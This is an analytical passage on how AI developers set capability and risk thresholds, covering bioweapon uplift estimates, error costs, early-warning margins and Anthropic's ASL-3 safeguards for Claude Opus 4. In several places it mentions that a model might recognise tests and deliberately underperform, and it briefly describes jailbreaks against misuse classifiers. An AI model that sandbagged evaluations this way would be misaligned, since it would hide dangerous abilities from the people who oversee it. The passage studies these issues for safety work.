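For example, a company might decide to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its AI model leads to a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people and would not otherwise have happened. These figures are invented. The company would then need a risk model of how such an attack could come about.

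| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Amateur groups that seriously try each year and turn to this model | 2 |
| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards and receives the model's full help | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a group produces a working weapon without the model | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a group with a working weapon releases it and kills more than a thousand people | 1 in 50 |

Multiplying the first, second and fourth values gives 2 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.002. The yearly risk the model adds is 0.002 times the increase in a group's chance of producing a weapon. Keeping that risk below 0.0001 limits the increase to 0.05, or five percentage points. A model therefore reaches the capability limit when its full help would raise amateurs' success rate from 1 percent to 6 percent.

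This also assumes that the model does not lead more groups to try and that it helps only with producing the weapon. It assumes that groups that fail to get past the safeguards gain nothing from the model, and that those that succeed could not have found the same help elsewhere. Finally, the company must assume that volunteers working with a harmless organism in a trial would do about as well as real attackers working with a dangerous one.

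If ten groups try each year instead of two, the limit falls from five percentage points to one, and nobody can say with confidence which number of groups is closer to the truth. If someone steals the model and removes its safeguards, the limit falls to a quarter of a point. Even the original limit would be hard to test, since a trial would need roughly 200 volunteers with the model and 200 without it to have a good chance of distinguishing a 6 percent success rate from a 1 percent one. Staff would probably use written tests instead, and would then also have to assume how scores relate to success in the laboratory.

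So the answer is far too uncertain to be the only basis for a release decision. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses matter most. Here, the reliability of the safeguards changes the permitted ability by a factor of twenty, which suggests that the company should test them at least as carefully as it tests the model. The calculation also gives critics specific numbers to dispute. If a biologist rejected the 1 in 50, for example, the company could recalculate the limit within minutes.

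### Outcomes that a model "uniquely" enables

Meta's 2025 framework was based on outcomes and did not use probabilities. In one of its scenarios, a model breaks into a company's fully updated and well-protected computer network without human help and steals its secrets or holds them to ransom, at a much lower cost than hired criminals. The framework had three levels. Meta would release a model that gave no significant help with any scenario, hold back one that gave significant help but could not yet "uniquely enable" a scenario, and stop developing one that could.

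Basing thresholds on scenarios of harm is attractive for models that are useful to both attackers and defenders. Skill in finding software flaws would not trigger a threshold by itself, because staff would have to show how it completes a chain of events that ends in disaster. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such scenarios may also stay useful longer than a list of abilities, because the ways to ruin a company change more slowly than models do.

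The main problem with the test is the word "uniquely", which, read strictly, means that the attack would be impossible without this particular model. Suppose five companies each offer a model that can break into the network. If any one of them withdrew its model, the criminals would use another, so none of the five uniquely enables the attack. All five could pass the test even though together they have made the attack possible. The first company to develop this ability would have to stop, but it could resume once a competitor had released a similar model.

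In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) object to Meta's wording because it defines risk relative to abilities that already exist. They found a related weakness in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies, which let each company consider competitors' practices when judging whether its own safeguards were adequate. Companies could then lower their standards together, each citing the others' practices.

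The companies' position has some merit, because if the same help is freely available elsewhere, withholding a model may protect nobody and deprive defenders of a good tool. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents the standard from slipping, but as it ages it will flag more and more models that add nothing to what attackers already have. A company could use the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a comparison with current tools to decide whether withholding it would help.

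Outsiders will struggle to check an outcome threshold. Meta withheld the details of how each scenario would unfold because it understandably did not want to publish instructions. A government tester with security clearance could review those details, but most researchers could not.

### What experts want and what companies have written

The Oxford survey, which the OECD helped run, gives some idea of which types of threshold experts prefer. In September and October 2024, the organisers invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The statements were grouped under 13 questions, including how to define thresholds, who should set them and what should follow a breach. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

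| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when more safeguards are warranted | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should help identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
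| Thresholds should be numerical, at least as ranges | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These averages fit the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues propose, though its central step, basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, got lukewarm support. Respondents from private companies were slightly against it on average (−0.08), while everyone else was in favour (0.70). The gap was wider on using compute to select systems for further scrutiny, which company respondents slightly opposed on average (−0.17) and the rest supported (0.79).

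The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* should not carry too much weight. Only 116 people finished it, and about three in five of those who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France. Its lead author, Jonas Schuett, also co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and several of the survey's statements follow that paper's categories. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and his co-authors concede that its questions may have suggested they are.

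Company policies are a long way from what the respondents asked for. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve developers in an assessment dated December 2025 and since revised. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

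Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research. These combined best practices would have scored lowest on risk analysis, which includes the choice of thresholds, at only 39 percent.

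The marks for risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept, were especially low. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Meta had described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, and xAI had given a figure for harm from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage). None of the twelve companies combined severity with probability, and almost none explained how it had set its tolerance or sought outside advice on it.

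The scoring has weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would do badly, and one that set a precise threshold far too high could do well. Their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

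The reported finding that no company had set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse seems a little unfair to xAI, whose rule of 1 in 20 restricted questions looks very much like one. The finding about probability is easier to verify. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but does not specify what yearly chance of it the company would accept. Without that number, nobody can derive a capability limit from the company's definition of harm, however good the rest of the data.

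## Base rates, error costs and where to draw the line

After choosing a capability test, a company still has to decide which score should trigger stricter safeguards. Suppose it asks each new model a hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses. If the safeguards apply from a score of 40, the company will impose them on many models that could not help anyone build a weapon. If they apply only from 90, it may release a dangerous model without them. Any threshold in between will produce some errors of both kinds. The best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how serious each kind of error is, neither of which the test measures.

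### Why moving the line trades one error for the other

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse where to set a threshold. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and Green and Swets (1966) applied it to the human senses in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Doctors, weather forecasters and aircraft inspectors face the same problem, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*.

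They illustrate it with glaucoma, an eye disease usually accompanied by high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes give pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Doctors who treat everyone with a reading of 30 or more will miss some people with the disease and treat some healthy people. If they lower the threshold to 20, they will find more of the disease but also treat more healthy people.

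Two rates describe how a test performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of dangerous cases the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. For breast X-rays, Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures of 80 percent sensitivity and 20 percent false positives at a fairly strict threshold. A more lenient threshold raises these to 95 percent and 50 percent. Doctors would then find cancer in 15 more of every 100 women who have it, and wrongly alarm 30 more of every 100 who do not.

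Reducing false positives and missed cases at the same time requires a more accurate test. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read a set of breast X-rays as usual, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With the false-positive rate held at 20 percent, their sensitivity rose from 67 to 80 percent. They could instead have kept sensitivity at 67 percent and cut the false-positive rate to 8 percent, or made smaller improvements in both. An AI developer might get a similar gain by replacing written questions with supervised laboratory trials, which should better distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

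It also helps to set the line explicitly. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians checked them for cracks with ultrasound. Some technicians reported cracks in almost none of the uncracked specimens, and others in almost all of them. Nobody had controlled how sure a technician had to be before reporting a crack. OpenAI's word "meaningful" leaves reviewers of AI models similar room for judgment.

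### The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the company knows about it. C_FP is the net cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the net cost of a miss, where "net" means compared with making the right decision about the same model. Acting is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not acting is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

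p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the company should act when danger is more likely than not. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Doctors know this as Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* describes the threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

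Because the costs are net, they depend on how well the safeguards work. If safeguards would prevent only half of the harm from a dangerous model, the cost of a miss is that half minus the cost of the safeguards. A company therefore needs a higher probability of danger to justify less effective safeguards.

A test result does not give p directly. What it provides is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that result is from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. The company has to combine this with the base rate, the share of dangerous models among those it assesses. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the combined rule, which in the terms used here is to act when

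likelihood ratio > (P(harmless) / P(dangerous)) × (C_FP / C_FN).

The evidence needed to act must be stronger when the danger is rarer, but it can be weaker when a miss would do more harm. Airport baggage screening shows how these considerations can conflict, as Landy points out. A missed bomb is a disaster, which favors searching a bag on slight suspicion, but hardly any bags contain one. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that one explosives detector, which would have caught 95 percent of bombs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of other bags, would have produced five million false alarms for every real bomb.

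A threshold that suits one group can therefore be badly wrong for another. Manufacturers of early HIV tests set their thresholds for screening donated blood, then kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. About 30 in every 100,000 low-risk donors had the virus, compared with 45,000 in every 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. With the same error costs in every group, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive diagnosis should have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors.

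The base rate of dangerous abilities among AI models rises as models improve. When almost no model could help with a weapon, a single high score was probably a fluke or a fault in the test. The same score deserves more weight once several competitors have models with that ability. A company that never updates its base rate will end up demanding too much evidence.

### A thousand assessments

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 assessments are of dangerous models. The test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, so it gives 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, and misses 5 dangerous models. This means 68 percent of the alarms are false, even though the test is right 90 percent of the time for both dangerous and safe models.

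If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, ignoring the alarms would be a serious mistake, even though two in three are false. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to 32 percent, far above the 4.8 percent at which acting becomes worthwhile. Counting each false alarm as one unit of cost, acting on every alarm costs 195 units (95 false alarms plus 5 misses at 20 units each). Ignoring them all costs 1,000 units (50 misses at 20 units each).

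The company needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. There are 95 false alarms for 45 true ones, so acting on alarms is right if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Among the 860 models that pass, 855 are harmless and 5 are dangerous. If a miss is more than 171 times as bad, the company should apply the safeguards even to those models, and the test result no longer affects the decision. Anyone who puts the ratio between 2.1 and 171 should act on the alarms and release the other models as usual.

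### Requiring a second alarm

One way to reduce the false alarms is to run a second test on the flagged models and act only if it flags them too. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. It wrongly flags 10 percent of the 95 harmless models, which cuts the false alarms to 9.5. But it also passes 10 percent of the 45 dangerous ones, which raises the number of misses from 5 to 9.5.

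The second test removes 85.5 false alarms but adds 4.5 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm (85.5 / 4.5 = 19). If a miss is 20 times as bad, acting on the first alarm is slightly better. This is because the two results cancel out when a model fails one test and passes the other, which returns the probability of danger to the base rate of 5 percent. That is just above the 4.8 percent at which the company should act.

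The company could also give the second test to the models that passed the first, and act if either test raises an alarm. The table compares these policies, excluding the cost of the tests.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Always act | 950 | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
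| Act on one test | 95 | 5 | 120 | 195 | 595 |
| Act only if both tests give an alarm | 9.5 | 9.5 | 57 | 199.5 | 959.5 |
| Act if either test gives an alarm | 180.5 | 0.5 | 183 | 190.5 | 230.5 |

Retesting models that raise an alarm is clearly the best policy when a miss is only moderately worse than a false alarm. When a miss is 100 times as bad, that policy is worse than skipping the test and applying the safeguards to every model. So for the most serious harms, a company should usually use its extra testing on models that seem safe. The usual instinct is to retest the models that raise an alarm, because an alarm threatens a product launch.

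Even after two alarms in a row, a condition can be unlikely if it is rare enough. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees have the virus. An employee who tests positive on both the screening test and a more accurate confirmatory test has only a 13 percent chance of being infected.

All of this assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which they seldom are in practice. Two biology tests may draw on the same textbooks, so a harmless model that has memorised those textbooks does well on both. If the same staff run both tests and give the model poor tools each time, they may miss the same ability twice. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly could hide a dangerous ability on any number of them.

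Suppose half of the 95 harmless models set off both tests for a shared reason, and the second test flags a tenth of the others. The second test then leaves about 52 false alarms instead of 9.5. If it still wrongly clears 4.5 of the dangerous models, using it is worthwhile only when a miss is less than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the second test always repeated the result of the first, the company would be paying for a test that added no information.

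*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers AI systems that vote on whether to accept a proposal, such as a piece of code. The number of votes an organisation should require depends on how strongly the systems' errors correlate, which can differ between good and bad proposals.

Questions within a single test can also overlap. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. These tests often include many prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, a thousand prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

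### How few failures can show

The example took the test's error rates as known, but developers have to estimate them from very few events, and often from none. If a model fails at a true rate of r, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an r of roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Drug safety staff use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

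A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for rude answers but not for instructions on making a weapon, because attackers can try thousands of times. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The largest of eight widely used test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. A limit estimated this way applies only to prompts like those in the test, so real attackers may succeed more often with other kinds of requests.

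Kaur also calculates how much evidence a release requires, given how bad it would be to release an unsafe model. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If unsafe models give harmful answers 1 percent of the time and acceptable ones half as often, the regulator needs 915 test prompts with no harmful answers. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the number rises to about 92,000.

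A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones helps much more than a longer test. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, the same error rates as in the thousand assessments above. If unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000, one unsuccessful campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure. The developer would still have to know the campaign's error rates. It could estimate the 90 percent by running the campaign against a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The 10 percent is harder to estimate, because someone would have to establish that a model is acceptable.

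When data are this scarce, using the worst plausible figure as a precaution can backfire. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes an experimental blood test given to Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Roughly one baby in 250,000 has the disorder.

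The test had never given a false alarm. Taking its false-positive rate to be zero would have made it certain that Casey was ill. In an earlier paper, *The First Positive* (2000), the same three researchers calculated that a rate of 1 in 13,000 would reduce the probability to 4.9 percent. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 13,000, which would bring the probability below 2 percent. So the supposedly cautious estimate made the alarm easier to dismiss. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the best estimate from all available information, which in Casey's case gave a probability of about 5 percent. An AI developer that assumes the worst about its test's false alarms could likewise end up ignoring a real one.

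Earlier experience can make up for some of the missing data. Winkler and colleagues consider a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. That result alone is consistent with a reaction rate of up to 1.8 percent. When they also take into account the old dye's reaction rate of 0.15 percent, the upper limit falls to about 0.11 percent. AI developers can use experience with earlier models in the same way, but with less confidence, because they build each new model to do things the previous one could not.

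### Outcomes that safeguards hide

Safeguards that prevent an attack also remove the evidence about whether they were needed, so experience improves these estimates less than it normally would. In the thousand assessments, the company applies safeguards to all 140 flagged models. If no attack follows, nobody can tell which 45 were dangerous. The company may hear about some of the 5 misses, because those models were released without the safeguards and someone may misuse them. Over time it can collect a few known misses and no confirmed false alarms, so it cannot calculate how often its alarms are right.

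Other fields face milder versions of this problem. Inspectors can be certain whether a metal part is cracked only by destroying it. Surgeons remove tissue mainly from patients with suspicious scans, so doctors confirm that other patients are healthy by waiting years to see whether symptoms appear. Swets and colleagues add that a test under evaluation should not be used to decide the right answer. An AI company breaks that rule if it cites a model's high score as proof that the alarm triggered by that score was justified.

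The company can recover some of the missing evidence by testing whether the unrestricted model gives volunteers real help, and by examining the misuse attempts its filters block to see whether anyone is seeking that help. Neither would show how many of the people seeking help would have gone on to hurt anyone.

### Who pays for each error

The costs of errors are at least as uncertain as the error rates, and people disagree about what to count. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows for medical, financial and psychological costs, as well as lost opportunities. For an AI model, a false alarm reduces the developer's sales and takes up staff time. It may also deprive a hospital of a tool for repairing its software. A miss mostly harms strangers, who may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

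This affects where a company will want to draw the line even if everyone there is honest. Suppose a miss costs society 20 times as much as a false alarm, but the company bears only a quarter of the cost of a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the whole cost of a false alarm. For the company, a miss is then only 5 times as costly as a false alarm. In the table, requiring two alarms costs the company 57 units, compared with 120 for acting on one, so it has a good commercial reason to confirm every alarm before acting. For society, requiring two alarms is slightly worse than acting on one, and it nearly doubles the number of dangerous models released without safeguards. Making the company liable for more of the cost of a miss would narrow this gap, as would having a regulator set the ratio.

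Professionals with no product to sell also disagree about where to draw the line. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres in which 43 percent would advise a patient against pregnancy if the probability of infection was above 15 percent, while another 30 percent would wait until it reached 95 percent. No court has ever specified how many patients who would not have been violent hospitals should detain to avoid discharging one who turns out to be.

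Swets and colleagues reply that any consistent threshold implies a judgment about the costs of misses and false alarms, even if no one has written it down. A company that acts only when danger is more likely than not treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, which few companies would defend if the danger were a biological weapon. Publishing the ratio of the two costs exposes a company to criticism but also lets others correct the ratio.

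### Harms that cannot be undone

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, but concedes that the estimates for biological weapons still lack important inputs. Expected cost is easiest to defend when losses are limited and decisions repeat, as they do for an insurer that pays many claims. A company whose model contributed to millions of deaths could not make up for it with savings from earlier releases. If the loss has no upper limit, the threshold C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) falls to zero, so any chance of danger would require action, and no test can show that the chance is zero.

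Testing helps little with very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if unsafe models fail less often than about once in 70,000 prompts, and acceptable models fail half as often as unsafe ones, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds that a model is unsafe. For such harms, Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad may not settle a decision, because extreme precaution also does harm, some of which may be catastrophic. Withholding a model could delay a vaccine, leave defenders without a tool that attackers already have, or give the market to a less careful company. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and withholding it carries a 1 in 20,000 chance. If catastrophe is infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite either way, so the two options can't be ranked.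 Comparing the probabilities instead favors withholding the model, but would favor releasing it if the two figures were swapped.

The objection does show that the decision should not rest on a single guess at how much harm an irreversible disaster would do. A company can reasonably also set an upper limit on the probability of disaster, as aviation regulators do, or place the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe, as some AI policies now do. Either way, it still needs to consider the downsides of the precaution itself.

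The cost of a needless precaution depends heavily on whether the company can reverse it. The company can end a delay when better evidence arrives, but it cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Suppose the net cost of missing a real danger is 1,000 times that of a needless month's delay. If a month is enough to find and fix the problem, the delay is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 percent. A permanent ban that prevented the same harm but cost 200 times as much as the delay would be worthwhile only above about 20 percent.

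## Early-warning levels and the "cannot rule out" standard

A test result goes out of date quickly. A developer that finds its model safely below the dangerous level in March may have a much better model by June, and if staff only start building safeguards then, they may not finish until October. The March result may also have been too low, because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. A developer therefore needs a second, lower level at which staff start building safeguards.

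### Calculating the margin

The distance between the two levels is the safety margin. It has to cover three things, which gives the formula

early-warning level = dangerous level − growth per month × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) − allowance for under-measured ability.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some scale of ability. Scores rise by 3 points a month, the developer tests every 3 months, and the safeguards take 4 months to build. Staff think their tests may understate a model's ability by up to 5 points. The early-warning level is then

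80 − 3 × (3 + 4) − 5 = 54.

In the worst case, a model scores just under 54 and nobody acts. The next test, three months later, puts it at 63. Staff start work and finish four months later, when the score is 75. The 5 hidden points bring the model's real ability to 80, so they finish just in time.

If growth doubles to 6 points a month, the early-warning level falls to 33. If the developer left it at 54, the model would score 72 at the next test, and its real ability would be 77. The model would become dangerous half a month later, three and a half months before the safeguards were ready.

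More frequent testing would not be enough to fix this. Even with daily testing, four months of preparation at the faster pace would use up 24 points, so the level would still have to be about 51. Building most of the safeguards ahead of time helps more. If staff then need only two weeks to switch them on, 54 is the right level again: 80 − 6 × (3 + 0.5) − 5 = 54.

The formula assumes steady growth, but a new model can be far better than the last one. A jump of 30 points could take scores from below the early-warning level to above the dangerous one, and the developer would then have to hold the model back until the safeguards were ready. Nobody knows the growth rate in advance, so it is safer to use the fastest plausible one. This makes false alarms more likely, since scores may stall at 60 after the developer has built safeguards for 80. Crossing the early-warning level should therefore usually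 start work on safeguards without restricting the model yet.

### How often to test

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" since the last one. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computation, so a fourfold increase means an improvement equal to training the old model with four times the computation. The policy also called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better ways of using the model. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. Google DeepMind's *FSF Technical Report* describes the company's original 2024 approach, which aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

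An interval based on compute gets shorter when progress speeds up. If growth doubles because effective compute is rising twice as fast, tests in the example come every month and a half, and the early-warning level falls to 42 instead of 33. This solves only part of the problem, because the engineers still need four months. Under Anthropic's policy, staff also made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the safeguards were in place.

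Google DeepMind no longer publishes a fixed interval between assessments. Under its April 2026 framework, it assesses each new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version again if the model has improved enough to undermine the case for considering it safe. The time between full assessments therefore depends on the product calendar, which may not match the time needed to build safeguards.

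### Ability that tests fail to measure

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine covered how often to test, but only seven covered elicitation. Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests on versions without safety training, since a model's refusals may mask its abilities. Testers also had to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. The policy included some headroom for improvements made after the tests, such as further training by someone who stole the model, but Anthropic called the size of such effects very difficult to estimate.

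Even careful testers can measure the wrong version of a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report published with the models, describes testing versions without safety training on a long virology task. The final versions, with safety training, scored higher. A trial with human volunteers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the one the company released.

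A developer could estimate part of the allowance by giving a second team more time and better tools and seeing how much the score rises. This would not expose a model that deliberately underperforms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance separately within its assessment of help with weapons.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish a fairly capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic used the experts' average score as its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that threshold, so the company learned little when Opus 4 passed it too.

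Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of the biological risk tests that Ho and Berg found at Anthropic, 50 percent at OpenAI and 80 percent at Google DeepMind. Saturation therefore weakens much of the evidence companies use to place models on the scale, and the formula is of little use if a score of 95 could mean a real ability of either 60 or 90.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

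Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. An alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is, with outside experts if necessary, and prepare a response. If they decide the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. They may also move it if progress is so fast that the margin is too small.

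Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the first models to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the company's older set of cybersecurity tests, which the company rates at the level of an experienced professional. In a newer and harder set, it solved none of 13 from start to finish. The company kept its safeguards in place.

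The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at cyber tasks and led to the same conclusion, according to a passage from its model card in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The alert had already prompted staff to prepare, but they could not use it to measure how much margin was left. A developer in that position needs a second alert closer to the critical level, or a harder test such as the newer set of challenges.

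The case of biological and other weapons of mass destruction is less clear. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, but after more analysis it decided that the model had not. The company then revised its method to measure more directly the real-world harm a model might add, and under the new method Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had improved on one set of biology tests and showed no significant change on another. The alert stopped because the company had changed what it measured. The change may well have been a correction, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it was.

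In 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which, like alert thresholds, sit below the critical levels. An alert threshold warns that a severe risk may be near, while a Tracked Capability Level marks a smaller risk that already matters and calls for proportionate safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's best-known use of a margin came in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold to be released with the ordinary protections, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it had not shown they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed,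 and it expected to have to correct mistakes in the first version.

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. The most direct test was an uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without a model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans, and the average score was 25 percent without Claude, 42 percent with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with Opus 4. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the average without Claude.

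| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the score without a model; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% counts against danger; above 80% counts as a sign of it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it, like earlier models |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | Beat them on 17 |
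| Getting past DNA suppliers' screening | A complete, workable design | None |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level in all four sets | Human level in three |

Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit in the planning trial, and every participant made at least one mistake that would have ruined the plan, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit. The numbers support this, because the groups were small and their scores varied widely. If the group without Claude had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the limit. Specialists who questioned Opus 4 for three days also found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made critical errors. Some outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

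The limits are hard to interpret. Ho and Berg note that five times a score of 25 percent is 125 percent, which nobody could reach if the marks stopped at 100. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible marks or the marking scheme. The trial also covered only planning, and the company acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in planning translates into real attacks, which require materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

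Under Anthropic's policy, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. Staff could not show this for Opus 4, but they concluded that it was well below the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to government weapons programmes.

The new safeguards against misuse centred on classifiers that checked requests and answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past the safeguards on question after question, because building a weapon would take long and repeated help. Anthropic explains in a report on these measures that slower, more powerful classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards. The company also had specialist firms watch public forums and black markets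 for new jailbreaks, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations with legitimate uses could get exemptions.

A second group of safeguards protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Another control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights were so large, this made a theft slower and easier to notice. The standard did not cover governments that targeted Anthropic specifically. A revision that took effect the same month also excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the old wording had excluded only those working for a state.

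Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It had prepared them early enough to release the model with them on, instead of delaying the release while engineers built them. This is the advantage of a short preparation time in the formula.

### Who has to prove what

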